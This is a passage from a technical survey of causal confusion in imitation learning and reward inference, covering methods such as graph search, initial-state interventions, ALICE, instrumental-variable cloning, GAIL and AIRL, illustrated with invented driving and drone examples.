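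Chen and colleagues argue that the search does not need separate features. They prove that a correct mapping from the action's true causes to the action is still the expert's rule, even if the features influence one another. They call features "disentangled" if they are independent of one another given the previous action. Position and velocity can fail that condition and still be separate inputs. The proof covers such cases, but not the rotated MountainCar, where no subset of the inputs contains the causes without the nuisance.

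Their robot results offer some practical support. After the six extra cubes disappeared, the robot succeeded in 48% of trials with features masked by a random graph, about twice the rate of the policy without masking, and in 82% with the graph found by the search. With every feature switched on, success fell to 2%.

That collapse probably has to do with the number of features. The image encoder produces 153,600, and a graph that includes each with an even chance will almost always keep close to half of them, so the network never trains on anything like the full set or on a graph with only a few causes. Chen and colleagues also suspect that the collapse comes from a lack of training with the full set. Estimating each of 153,600 regression weights accurately would take far more episodes than anyone is likely to run, and they acknowledge that they need a more efficient search. Their result shows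 that the procedure can find a useful mask, but it is much weaker evidence that the mask identifies the causes.

### What policy execution takes for granted

De Haan and colleagues propose policy execution for cases where the learner has only recorded demonstrations and cannot query the expert. Their example is a human driver, whom nobody would put in dangerous situations to see what happens. But policy execution requires running the candidate policies in an environment, and one of them may never brake, so outside a simulator it is hardly safer than putting the driver in those situations.

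It also needs the true return, so someone has to score each episode by the task's actual reward, although a single total at the end is enough. An appendix by de Haan and colleagues treats the search as a reinforcement learning problem with one decision, the choice of graph. Reinforcement learning from scratch would use the return to learn everything about driving. Here the network has already learned from the demonstrations how to act under each graph. The return is needed only to choose which features to keep, so a few dozen episodes can be enough.

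Using returns to choose the graph may work well for cloning, because it is often easier to judge whether a whole trip went well than to specify a reward for every moment of it. For reward inference it is circular, because the learner is trying to find the true return. The same masking could produce a graph-conditioned reward, but the learner would need another way to choose the graph, such as observing an expert's choices in new situations.

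### Intervening only on the starting state

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a later method that needs neither the return nor answers from the expert. It intervenes only at the start of each demonstration. Experimenters can often choose where a car starts, even though they can rarely set a brake light in the middle of a drive.

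No earlier observation or action can confound the first step of a run. The only possible confounder is the random process that sets up the run, and the experimenters rule it out by sampling the starting state themselves. The expert then demonstrates the task from each of these starting states. For each feature, the method looks for a state variable that is statistically related both to the feature at the first step and to one of the expert's actions within the next few steps. If it finds none, it masks the feature. It then clones the expert using the remaining features. Unlike the PC algorithm, the method does not condition on the past, so the exact relationships that made the test fail in MountainCar do not cause the same problem.

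Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, given unlimited demonstrations, the method will almost surely not mask a feature that the expert uses. They assume, among other things, that the expert's rule stays the same over time and that the expert reacts only to features that derive from the underlying physical state. They also prove that if the test would find a correct mask without randomizing the start, it would also find it with randomization, and that in some systems the test works only with randomization.

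The method does not guarantee that every feature it keeps influences the expert's actions, so some nuisance features will remain. A speedometer depends on the car's speed, and speed affects when the driver brakes, so the method would keep the speedometer even if the driver never looked at it.

The experiments used two simulated tasks. In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole upright, and a colored square in the corner of the image showed the last force on the cart. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to reach a target, and the position of a red dot showed the last pair of torques. With 1,000 expert demonstrations for CartPole and 2,000 for Reacher, the masked policy did much better than plain cloning in both. In CartPole it did nearly as well as a policy trained on images with the square covered by hand. In Reacher a gap remained, which Pfrommer and colleagues attribute to a β-VAE that had not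 fully separated the features.

Both tasks made the nuisance easy to detect. No previous action exists at the first step, so the experimenters gave the square and the dot random values there, which guaranteed that neither was related to the starting state. A real brake light might be related to it. A driver who starts on a hill probably already has a foot on the brake, so the light is related to the slope. Because the slope is also related to what the driver does next, the method keeps the light. The proof also requires starting states that cover every possibility. For a car, the expert would have to drive from some states that begin at full speed a few meters from a pedestrian.

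## Whether the failure is causal or a shift in the inputs

Graph search and randomized starting states are both meant to find out which inputs cause the expert's actions, but finding this out may be unnecessary. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) argues that the brake-light failure is ordinary covariate shift, caused by the policy's own actions. If so, better demonstrations would fix it.

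### The objection

Their argument starts from the usual condition for a state and an action to be unconfounded:

$$P(a_t\mid do(s_t))=P(a_t\mid s_t)$$

De Haan and colleagues call the previous observation and action, $Z^t$, a confounder. In their graph, however, $Z^t$ affects the expert's action only through the current features, and the learner sees all of those. The expert therefore responds to a given whole observation in the same way whether it arose by itself or somebody arranged it.

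This is consistent with the example of the mechanic who rewires the lamp. The probability of braking dropped from 95% to about 3% there, but those figures are conditional on the light alone. Suppose the driver brakes exactly when a pedestrian is in the road. When the light is on and the road is empty, the driver doesn't brake, whether or not the mechanic has rewired the lamp. The whole image and the braking are therefore not confounded, even though the light and the braking are.

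The next premise is the standard result that cloning recovers the expert's policy given unlimited data, demonstrations that cover every state, and a policy class that includes the expert's. If a clone fails despite seeing everything the expert saw, at least one of these conditions must be false. Spencer and colleagues blame the 2019 failures on limited data, networks that could not fit the expert's policy, or both.

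A small error can still do great damage when the network is driving, because if it relies on the previous action, its own mistakes become its inputs. If it brakes wrongly once, its previous action is now "brake", so it brakes again.

Spencer and colleagues concede that a truly hidden confounder would make cloning fail even with unlimited data, but they could not find one in the 2019 experiments. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues agree in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (2022), though two of them also wrote the original objection. More tellingly, de Haan is also a lead author of *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022), which describes the 2019 setting as one with a fully observed state.

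The objection is right about the word "confounder", but it makes a strong assumption, that the data has full coverage. A driver who always brakes in good time never produces a frame with a pedestrian two meters ahead and the brake light off, but a clone can easily end up in that situation. Two policies may match on every recorded frame and still disagree about this one, and knowing that the light doesn't cause the driver to brake would help to choose between them. Causal knowledge can therefore make up for missing data even when every relevant variable is observed. De Haan and colleagues themselves present causal confusion as one effect of the shift in inputs.

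### Three regimes of covariate shift

How much the shift matters depends on the task. Suppose a run lasts $T$ steps, and let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the clone errs, meaning it disagrees with the expert, on a step in the expert's own states. If errors stayed isolated, the expected number of errors would be $T\epsilon$. In the worst case, one error takes the clone into unfamiliar states and it errs on every step from then on. Each of the $T$ steps then has a chance $\epsilon$ of starting a failure that lasts up to $T$ steps, so the expected number of errors is at most $T^2\epsilon$. For one minute of driving at ten frames a second and an error rate of 0.1%, the expected number of wrong frames is 0.6 if errors stay isolated and up to 360 in the worst case.

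Whether the worst case can happen depends on how much more often the learner visits a state than the expert did. Spencer and colleagues measure this by the density ratio, where $\rho(s)$ is the share of time spent in state $s$:

$$\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}\le C\quad\text{for every state } s$$

They distinguish three regimes.

| Regime | Policy class includes the expert | Expert visits every state | Bound for cloning | What else the learner needs |
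|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | yes | not required | error near zero with enough data | nothing |
| Goldilocks | no | yes, so $C$ is finite | the smaller of $TC\epsilon$ and $T^2\epsilon$ | a simulator |
| Hard | no | no | $T^2\epsilon$ | an expert to query |

In the Goldilocks regime, their method, ALICE, can reduce the bound to about $T\epsilon$ without new demonstrations. One version runs the current policy in a simulator, estimates the density ratio for each recorded state, and weights the training examples by it, so that states the clone visits more often than the expert count for more. The guarantee depends on estimating the ratio well. When one wrong action does irreparable harm, such as driving off a cliff, no method avoids the worst case, not even querying the expert, as DAgger does.

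### Plain cloning on the standard benchmarks

Spencer and colleagues also tested cloning on common control tasks, using 25 expert trajectories for each task and averaging over seven random seeds. The last column gives results for a clone that also received the previous action.

| Task | Expert | Clone | Clone with previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 | −78.4 | −80.0 |
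| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| Reacher | −4.4 | −4.9 | −4.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 | 4,388 | 4,338 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 | 2,919 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 | 4,451 |

Plain cloning came close to the expert on almost every benchmark, which left ALICE no room to show an improvement. Spencer and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks all belong to the easy regime and that the field needs harder ones. They attribute earlier reports of cloning performing poorly to poor optimization and unsuitable networks.

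MountainCar matters most to the dispute about causes because it is one of the five tasks from 2019. Seeing the previous action did not hurt the clone on MountainCar, which is good evidence that the earlier failure there depended on the amount of data and training. The table includes none of the Atari games, and Hopper appears only in a test without the previous action. The averages for Walker2d and Ant fell by 17% and 13% when the clone saw the previous action, but results varied so much between runs that this could be chance.

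### The pedestrian example under each account

The invented car with a pedestrian detector shows when each side is right. Suppose first that the detector is perfect. The expert brakes exactly when it fires, so the light gives no further information about when the expert brakes. The light and the detector disagree on 5% of recorded frames, when a pedestrian has just appeared or just left. With enough of these frames, a clone learns to follow the detector.

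If a clone copies the light anyway and starts with the light off, it never brakes. It spends half its time with a pedestrian in the road and the light off, compared with 2.5% for the expert, a density ratio of 20. With an error rate of 5% on the recordings, the bound $TC\epsilon$ allows it to be wrong on every frame. It is wrong on only half of them, because half of its recorded errors occur with the light on, which it never sees. Weighting the recordings by the density ratio raises the weighted error of copying the light from 5% to 50%, and training then favors the detector, as Spencer and colleagues would predict.

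Now let the detector be right only 90% of the time. The expert sees the pedestrian directly, but the learner doesn't, so the pedestrian's presence is a hidden confounder. When the detector fires and the light is off, the expert brakes on 32% of recorded frames. If somebody disconnected the lamp, it would carry no information about the road, and only the detector would matter:

$$P(\text{brake}\mid\text{fires, light off})\approx0.32,\qquad P(\text{brake}\mid\text{fires},\,do(\text{light off}))=0.90$$

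The clone that never brakes has the same problem as a car with a disconnected lamp. Reweighting the data by the learner's inputs cannot help, because identical frames keep their recorded actions, and only 32% of those actions are braking. Weights based on the pedestrians' actual positions would work, but the recordings don't include those positions. This is more than covariate shift, because the right response to the same input has changed.

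So the same dashboard can produce either a causal failure or a shift in the inputs, depending on what the camera shows. The illustration by de Haan and colleagues fits their critics' account better than their own because the pedestrian is visible.

### When a policy can be imitated

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, work out what the learner has to see. They call an expert's performance imitable if the recordings determine a policy $\pi$ that earns the same distribution of reward $Y$ as the expert,

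$$P(y\mid do(\pi))=P(y)$$

in every model that fits the causal graph. The reward itself stays hidden. Their first theorem covers the simple case: if the learner sees every direct cause of the expert's action, cloning always works. Spencer and colleagues cite this in support of their objection.

When the learner observes less than the expert, the $\pi$-backdoor condition determines whether the learner can imitate the expert. To check it, one draws the causal graph, including the hidden variables, and deletes the arrows that leave the action. Any remaining path between action and reward reflects a common cause. The expert is imitable if and only if some set of inputs available to the learner blocks all of these paths, and the right policy then clones the expert's action from those inputs alone. In the drone footage without tail lights, the path runs from the action back to the tail light and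 on to the reward. No recorded variable blocks it, so the clone earns only half the driver's reward.

The condition can also exclude an input. In another invented example, a delivery driver takes the bridge on half of all days, following a rota unrelated to the weather. The bridge is also icy on half of all days, and all that matters is how often the van crosses on ice. A dashboard alert comes on if the rota calls for the bridge or the bridge is icy. The driver ignores the alert, but it is the only input the learner sees.

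The driver crosses on ice on 25% of days, and so does a clone that ignores the alert and takes the bridge at random half the time. A clone that uses the alert predicts the driver better, taking the bridge on two thirds of the days with an alert and never on the others. But because the alert is always on when there is ice, this clone crosses on ice on 33% of days. The alert has two separate causes, and conditioning on it makes them correlated. The extra input improves prediction but worsens behavior however much data there is, so this is a better example of a causal failure than the brake light with a visible pedestrian.

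Using the condition requires a graph, which usually can't be determined from recordings. Zhang and colleagues show that the probabilities in the data sometimes make imitation possible when the graph alone does not. Knowing that some independences hold only in certain contexts can also help. Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, consider a driver who obeys a speed limit that the data omit. In heavy traffic the limit makes no difference, so a clone can still match the driver there. The ordinary condition takes one efficient test on the graph, but they prove that deciding whether imitation is possible becomes NP-hard with context-specific independences.

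Methods that used a version of the condition for sequences of decisions were once suited only to short tasks with few variables. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) combined that version with two newer inverse reinforcement learning objectives. The resulting methods did substantially better on long tasks and sometimes surpassed the expert. In the paper's tests, methods that ignored the confounding learned no meaningful behavior.

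### Noise that lasts more than one step

Some confounders are hidden from the expert as well. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a pilot who flies a quadcopter in a persistent wind. The recorded action is the pilot's intended action $\pi_E(s_t)$ plus the wind, and each gust $u$ lasts for two steps:

$$a_t=\pi_E(s_t)+u_t+u_{t-1}$$

The gust $u_{t-1}$ also pushed the aircraft one step earlier, so it affects both the current position and the current recorded action. A small calculation shows the harm. Let $s_t$ be the distance from the intended line, let each action add to it, and let the pilot aim to correct half the distance, so that $\pi_E(s)=-0.5s$. The gusts are independent and have variance 1. The variance of $s_t$ is then 4, and its covariance with the current wind is 1. Regressing the recorded actions on position gives

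$$-0.5+\frac{1}{4}=-0.25$$

The clone corrects only half as strongly as the pilot intended, because the wind that pushed the aircraft off its line is often still blowing and cancels part of the recorded correction. In the same wind, the clone typically strays about 40% farther from the line than the pilot does. Training on more flights would make the estimate of the correction strength more precise, but it would still be half of what the pilot intended.

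Economists deal with this kind of problem by using an instrument, a variable that influences the input, is independent of the confounder, and affects the outcome only through the input. The previous position $s_{t-1}$ qualifies, since the gust $u_{t-1}$ had not yet acted on it. Dividing two covariances recovers the pilot's rule:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s_{t-1},a_t)}{\mathrm{Cov}(s_{t-1},s_t)}=\frac{-1.5}{3}=-0.5$$

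Swamy and colleagues extend the idea to neural networks in two ways. DoubIL clones the expert, uses the clone and a simulator to generate a new current state from each previous state, and then trains a second policy to predict the recorded action from the generated state. The generated state contains fresh noise, unrelated to the noise in the recorded action. ResiduIL, which needs no simulator, trains the policy against an adversary that tries to predict the policy's remaining errors from the previous state. If the adversary cannot predict them, the confounding has been removed.

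They tested both methods on trained experts in LunarLander, HalfCheetah and Ant, with artificial noise that carried over from one step to the next. Both did better than cloning, and in HalfCheetah and Ant they nearly matched the expert with enough data. The methods' error bound still grows with $T^2$. It also gets worse if the noise lasts longer, because the learner then has to use an older, less informative state as its instrument.

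The same work provides a test for confounding. If the noise is additive and the instrument is valid, the difference between the cloned policy and the instrumental one equals the average noise in each state. In the quadcopter example this difference is $0.25s$, so the confounding has the largest effect far from the line. If the two policies agree on a large dataset, this kind of noise is probably not the problem.

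*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) treats this noise together with variables that the expert sees. In its airline pricing example, the expert knows about seasonal demand, which the data omit, while fluctuating operating costs alter the final price without the expert's knowledge. The learner should use past prices to infer demand, but those prices also reflect the costs. The paper's method, DML-IL, uses the history up to $k$ steps ago as its instrument, where $k$ is large enough for the noise to have become independent. It learns to generate the missing $k$ steps and the action that follows them, then trains a policy to predict this generated action from the generated history.

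In a simulated ticket market, plain cloning from 40 trajectories of 500 steps each earned little more than a random policy. Giving the clone the history did not help as long as the noise remained. ResiduIL removed much of the noise but could not infer demand. DML-IL came closest to the expert, but its advantage shrank as $k$ grew, and at $k=20$ it did about as well as ResiduIL. The ranking was similar in three simulated robot tasks where only the expert knew the target speed.

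These results assume that the noise adds to the action and dies out within a known time $k$. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that $k$ generally cannot be verified from data and that additivity often fails in healthcare. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem with a test for finding a valid instrument when confounders influence actions over several steps.

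### Inferring what the expert knew

If the hidden variable stays the same for a whole run, a policy with memory might be able to infer it during the run. Vuorio and colleagues imagine drivers who slow down because the forecast mentions ice. A clone that can't see the forecast could learn from the recordings that fast driving means no ice. On the road, it would then treat its own speed as evidence that the road is safe.

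They illustrate the error with five slot machines. The best one pays out with probability 3/4 and the others with probability 1/4. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. A clone that reads the history starts by picking a machine at random. Suppose it loses. If it treats its own choice as an expert's choice, Bayes' rule gives that machine a 33% chance of being the best, twice that of any other. If it uses only the loss as evidence, the chance is 8%. The first calculation leads the clone to repeat its choice. The car with the noisy detector makes a similar mistake when it treats its own brake light as evidence about pedestrians.

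Vuorio and colleagues get the second calculation by letting the learner explore the environment by itself. The learner's actions do not depend on the hidden variable, so a model trained on this exploration can infer the variable only from how the environment responds. They then apply the model to the expert's recordings and clone the expert given the inferred value. In three simulated control tasks, this method clearly beat cloning with memory. It matched DAgger in two and came close in the third, without querying the expert.

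### Better coverage or causal tools

The choice between the two accounts depends on whether the learner's inputs include everything the expert acted on. If they do, the learner needs recordings of more varied situations, including recoveries, and a network that can fit them. Masking inputs or searching over causal graphs may still reduce the data needed, but cloning could find the same policy without them. The inputs were probably complete for the robot policies whose trouble with long histories faded as Agarwal and colleagues added demonstrations.

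If the expert saw more than the learner can, or if noise that persisted over time affected the recorded actions, more recordings of the same kind will not help. The learner needs a better sensor, expert answers for the situations it encounters itself, a valid instrumental variable, or its own experiments. Knowing the causal graph can show which inputs to leave out, but sometimes no choice of inputs is good enough.

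Real systems can have both problems. A sensible first check is to add demonstrations and see whether the gap closes, but it could also stay open because the new demonstrations missed the same rare states. Asking the expert about frames from the clone's own driving is more informative. If the expert's answers differ from the recorded actions for the same inputs, something that affects the action is missing from the inputs.

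This distinction matters for reward inference because letting the learner act while it trains, as many inverse reinforcement learning methods do, should help when the problem is coverage. Whether this helps with hidden confounding is harder to judge. Vuorio and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning can in theory match the expert in their setting, but generative adversarial imitation learning beat cloning only in LunarLander and did worse in HalfCheetah and Ant. It also failed on the slot machines, where a policy that always plays the same machine can maximize the learned reward even though the expert varies its choice.

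## What causes an action and what a reward values

A cloned policy goes wrong when it responds to something that did not cause the expert's action. A reward function assigns value to outcomes and doesn't list the causes of actions. Drivers respond to many things they don't care about in themselves, and they care about some outcomes that never occur in the recordings. A learner could therefore know everything that caused a driver to brake without knowing what the driver was trying to achieve or avoid.

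### Causes without value, and value without a visible cause

The brake light on the dashboard neither causes the driver to brake nor matters to the driver, but a clone can still use it as an input. This is different for a learner that infers a reward, because a reward affects behavior only through the difference it makes between one action and another. If the light is on now, it is on whether or not the driver brakes next, so giving it a value adds the same amount to both options and doesn't change the choice. That value can affect the choice only through whether the next action turns the light on.

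This protection is incomplete because a flexible reward function could assign a high value to braking whenever the light is already on, which is the clone's rule written as a reward.

The brake lights of the car ahead cause the driver's action. Jamshidi and colleagues list them, along with weather and traffic, among the things that determine a driver's speed. But drivers presumably mind the shrinking gap that usually follows, not the lights themselves.

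In the drone example from Zhang and colleagues, the reward depends on the tail light of the car ahead. Their model covers a single decision, so its reward has to account for later consequences, such as a collision. They also consider a version in which the tail light still affects the driver but not the reward. In that version, a clone that never sees the tail light can earn the same reward as the driver. A learner can therefore match the demonstrator's reward without observing a cause of the action, if the reward does not depend on that cause.

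Inferring a reward does not make up for footage that omits the tail light of the car ahead. Zhang and colleagues point out that IRL, like cloning, assumes that the learner sees what the expert saw. If the footage does show the light, a learner might assign the light its own value in the reward. That value could be anything, because the driver's actions don't change another car's lights. It would be harmless unless the learner's car could influence the driver ahead, for instance by tailgating.

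A crosswind is a cause that no driver values, and it can hide what the driver does value. In a simple invented model, let $x_t$ be the car's distance from the middle of the lane, $w_t$ the push from the wind and $a_t$ the steering correction:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+w_t+a_t$$

The driver wants only to stay in the middle, feels the wind $w_t$, and steers exactly against each gust, so $a_t=-w_t$. In the recordings, the car's position $x_t$ is always zero. A clone learns to steer against the wind. Position explains none of the steering because it never changes, even though it is all the driver cares about.

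A learner that knows the equation can infer this goal, which is useful in a different car. If the same turn of the wheel has twice the effect there, the clone's correction carries the car as far to one side as the wind would have blown it to the other. A learner that values the middle of the lane halves the correction. But the inference depends on an accurate equation. If the learner's model leaves out the wind, the learner might conclude from the driver's constant left steering that the driver wants to be farther left.

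| Feature | Causes the driver's action | Valued in itself |
|---|---|---|
| Own dashboard light | no, braking causes it | no |
| Brake lights of the car ahead | yes | no |
| Crosswind | yes | no |
| Position in the lane | yes, but a good driver keeps it constant | yes |
| Hitting a pedestrian | not in the recordings, where it never happens | yes, as something to avoid |

The 2019 definition of causal confusion, a failure from misidentifying the causes of the expert's actions, therefore doesn't transfer directly to rewards. In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) instead call a correlation in a learned reward spurious if a policy optimizing that reward no longer performs well when the environment's dynamics or starting states change. They are mainly concerned with demonstrations pooled from several experts, where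 a reward can include one expert's habits as if they were part of the task. Their definition also covers a reward that values the dashboard light.

### A driver with three weights

The following one-step example is an illustration, not an experiment. At each decision a driver either goes or brakes. Going earns $m$ for progress, minus a penalty $c$ if it takes the car toward a pedestrian. Braking always switches on the dashboard light, and having the light on is worth $l$. The driver chooses by the maximum-entropy rule, also called softmax, so the probability of going depends on the difference between the two rewards:

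$$P(\text{go}\mid\text{clear road})=\sigma(m-l),\qquad P(\text{go}\mid\text{pedestrian})=\sigma(m-l-c)$$

Here $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns a difference in reward into a probability.

Suppose that the driver goes 95% of the time on a clear road and 5% of the time with a pedestrian ahead. The odds of going are then 19 to 1 and 1 to 19. The natural logarithm of 19 is 2.94, so $m-l=2.94$ and $m-l-c=-2.94$, which makes $c=5.89$. The recordings determine the penalty for the pedestrian, $c$, but only the difference between $m$ and $l$, because any pair with that difference fits equally well.

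The pairs make different predictions in a car with a dead bulb, where braking doesn't turn on the light and earns 0 instead of $l$. The table shows how often the driver would go under each reward.

| $m$ | $l$ | Clear road, working bulb | Pedestrian, working bulb | Clear road, dead bulb | Pedestrian, dead bulb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.94 | 0 | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| 1.47 | −1.47 | 95% | 5% | 81% | 1.2% |
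| 0 | −2.94 | 95% | 5% | 50% | 0.3% |
| 5.89 | 2.94 | 95% | 5% | 99.7% | 50% |

With $m=0$ and $l=-2.94$, the learner infers that the driver doesn't care about making progress and moves only to keep the light off. Without the light, this reward predicts that the car will stop on a clear road half the time. The opposite error is more dangerous. With $l=2.94$, the learner attributes braking at a pedestrian partly to the driver liking the light to come on. If the bulb is dead, this reward predicts that the car will drive at the pedestrian half the time.

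Standard fitting would not choose the sensible pair. If both weights start at zero, each gradient step that raises $m$ lowers $l$ by the same amount, because every decision that adds progress removes a lit lamp. The fit ends at $m=1.47$ and $l=-1.47$, so the lamp accounts for half of the reward difference between making progress and not. These weights already reproduce the driver's average progress and average number of lit frames, so the training data gives no reason to change them.

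The dashboard clone fails the first time it drives, even in the car that produced the recordings. In that same car, all four rewards lead to the right behavior, because the learner considers what each action will bring about and doesn't need to copy the light. As a result, if the learner infers a reward that values the light, neither held-out recordings nor a test drive would reveal the mistake, and it could go unnoticed until a bulb fails.

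A driver who never made a mistake would reveal even less. If the driver always went when the road was clear and always braked for pedestrians, the learner could conclude only that $m$ is larger than $l$ and that $c$ is larger than $m - l$.

### Many rewards for the same behavior

Adding the same number to $m$ and $l$ leaves the driver's behavior unchanged because it raises both options equally. This is a small case of potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and change the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ as follows:

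$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state. Every course of action from the same start gains or loses the same amount, so the best one does not change.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows which changes to a reward a learner cannot detect from any amount of data. If the learner knows a softmax expert's exact probability of every action in every state, the only undetectable changes are shaping, S′-redistribution and combinations of the two. S′-redistribution moves reward among the states that might follow an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. It also allows any reward for a next state that never follows the action. While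 the bulb works, braking always lights the lamp, so the recordings place no limit on the reward for a dark lamp after braking.

They prove that, for any choice of expected reward for each action in each state, some reward function fits the original data perfectly and yields exactly those expected rewards in a new environment, wherever the new dynamics differ from the old. This is a worst case, and it depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. The three-weight driver is more constrained, with only one number left free, but a wrong value for that number is enough to send the car toward a pedestrian.

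Different rewards can fit the same demonstrations, but this ambiguity doesn't affect which policy is best if the environment stays the same. Skalse and colleagues show that all rewards that fit a softmax expert have the same optimal policies in that environment. They assume unlimited data and an expert who follows the softmax rule, and they acknowledge that human demonstrators rarely follow it.

The same work finds less ambiguity in preferences, which bear on demonstrations only by analogy. If a judge compares every possible pair of clips, including single steps and empty clips, and errs according to the Bradley-Terry model, the judgments determine the reward of every transition that can occur. A judge could separate $m$ from $l$ by comparing a moment of driving with an empty clip, a comparison that the driver's choices never include. The judgments still would not directly determine the value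 of braking with a dark lamp, because no clip could show it.

Shaping leaves the best policies the same in every environment, provided that the reward still depends on the state that actually follows. According to *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), the best policies can change when a learner builds the old dynamics into the reward. In the dashboard light example, suppose the potential is 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off. Switching the light on then earns a bonus of $\gamma$, and the next step cancels it. Now suppose the learner stores the bonus as a reward for pressing the brake, since the two always occurred together. If the bulb is dead, pressing the brake still earns the bonus, but the light never comes on, so nothing cancels it. An optimizer can collect the bonus repeatedly by keeping the brake pressed.

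Some researchers keep every reward that fits the demonstrations instead of picking one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes the feasible reward set, which contains all rewards under which the demonstrated behavior is optimal. Linear constraints define the set, so a computer can search it efficiently. It still contains useless rewards, such as a constant one.

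Their version allows for several imperfect demonstrators. Each has a stated limit on how far their behavior falls short of optimal, and a reward stays in the set only if it is consistent with every limit. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, and it is sure to shrink the set if the new demonstrator does things nobody has yet done and does them well enough. For example, if earlier demonstrators covered 50 combinations of situation and action, a new one who spends 20% of the time outside them must come within 0.004 of the best average reward to guarantee that the set shrinks, on a scale where the rewards of all combinations sum to 1. If a limit is wrong, the true reward may drop out of the set.

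Demonstrations from more drivers, good or bad, will not determine the lamp's value in the reward as long as their bulbs work. The drivers might brake in new places and for new reasons, but the lamp would still be lit every time they braked.

### Matching the expert's situations as well as the actions

Some methods use the consequences of actions without aiming to produce a lasting reward function. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the best known of these, GAIL, which trains two networks, a policy and a discriminator, against each other. The discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the policy's. The policy acts in the environment and earns reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. As the policy improves, the discriminator has to rely on subtler differences.

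The policy's target is the expert's occupancy measure, which is how often each pair of state and action occurs when a policy $\pi$ runs, with later steps discounted:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t=s\mid\pi)$$

Ho and Ermon prove that IRL followed by reinforcement learning implicitly matches the policy's occupancy measure to the expert's, and that the match is exact if nothing restricts the reward. GAIL relaxes this requirement because exactly matching a limited set of recordings would forbid everything the expert happened not to do in them. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) writes the objective that GAIL minimizes as the Jensen-Shannon divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between the two occupancy measures, minus a bonus for randomness in the policy.

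The hypothetical car with a perfect pedestrian detector shows why this should avoid the brake-light error. The table compares the expert's frames with those of the clone that bases its braking on the brake light and so never brakes.

| Pedestrian | Light | Action | Share of expert's frames | Share of clone's frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | on | brake | 47.5% | 0% |
| yes | off | brake | 2.5% | 0% |
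| yes | off | go | 0% | 50% |
| no | on | go | 2.5% | 0% |
| no | off | go | 47.5% | 50% |

More than half of the clone's distribution does not overlap with the expert's. Half its frames show a car driving at a pedestrian with the light off, which the expert never does, so a discriminator could easily pick them out. Cloning checks the learner's actions only in situations the expert created, while GAIL also checks the situations the learner creates.

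This agrees with an appendix by de Haan and colleagues. GAIL's average training curves did not differ significantly with and without the expert's previous action, and they conclude that causal confusion is not an issue with GAIL. After about 1,500 episodes in Hopper, GAIL also did better than their search with expert queries.

The evidence is narrower than the conclusion. GAIL never rose above chance in any of the Atari games, so those games can't show whether the extra input would have misled it. De Haan and colleagues did not run it on MountainCar, saying that standard implementations cannot handle discrete actions, although the Atari games also have discrete actions. GAIL demonstrably worked only on Hopper, and the lack of a significant difference there doesn't prove that the extra input had no effect. Learning from images may also be riskier, because a discriminator can rely on visual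 details unrelated to the task.

Hidden confounding would also limit GAIL. Ho and Ermon's result assumes that the policy sees the full state. Suppose the pedestrian detector is right only 90% of the time and the learner sees only the detector's signal and the light. To match the expert exactly, a policy that uses only the current readings would have to brake as often as the expert does for each combination of readings. But then the light and the detector would agree on about 73% of frames, compared with 86% in the recordings. No such policy can match the expert exactly, so the discriminator can always detect some difference. This may partly explain why GAIL had mixed results in the experiments by Vuorio and colleagues, where the expert had information that the learner lacked.

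GAIL's discriminator also makes a poor fixed reward, because its score depends on the policy it is currently being trained to distinguish from the expert. If that policy is the clone that never brakes, for example, a lit lamp always indicates the expert. The discriminator could then simply give high scores when the lamp is lit, which would usefully push the policy to start braking. But if someone froze the discriminator at that stage and optimized its score, the car might brake all the time.

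GAIL's discriminator does not provide a useful reward even after training has finished. Fu and colleagues point out that once the policy matches the expert, the best discriminator can only guess, so it outputs 0.5 for every state and action. A constant reward gives no reason to prefer one action to another. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, does not fully classify GAIL as IRL because it does not recover the reward function. GAIL produces a policy, which can be as poorly suited to a changed environment as one learned by behavioral cloning.

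### Rewards that survive a change in dynamics

Fu and colleagues set out to keep the adversarial training but end up with a usable reward. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), gives the discriminator a fixed form:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

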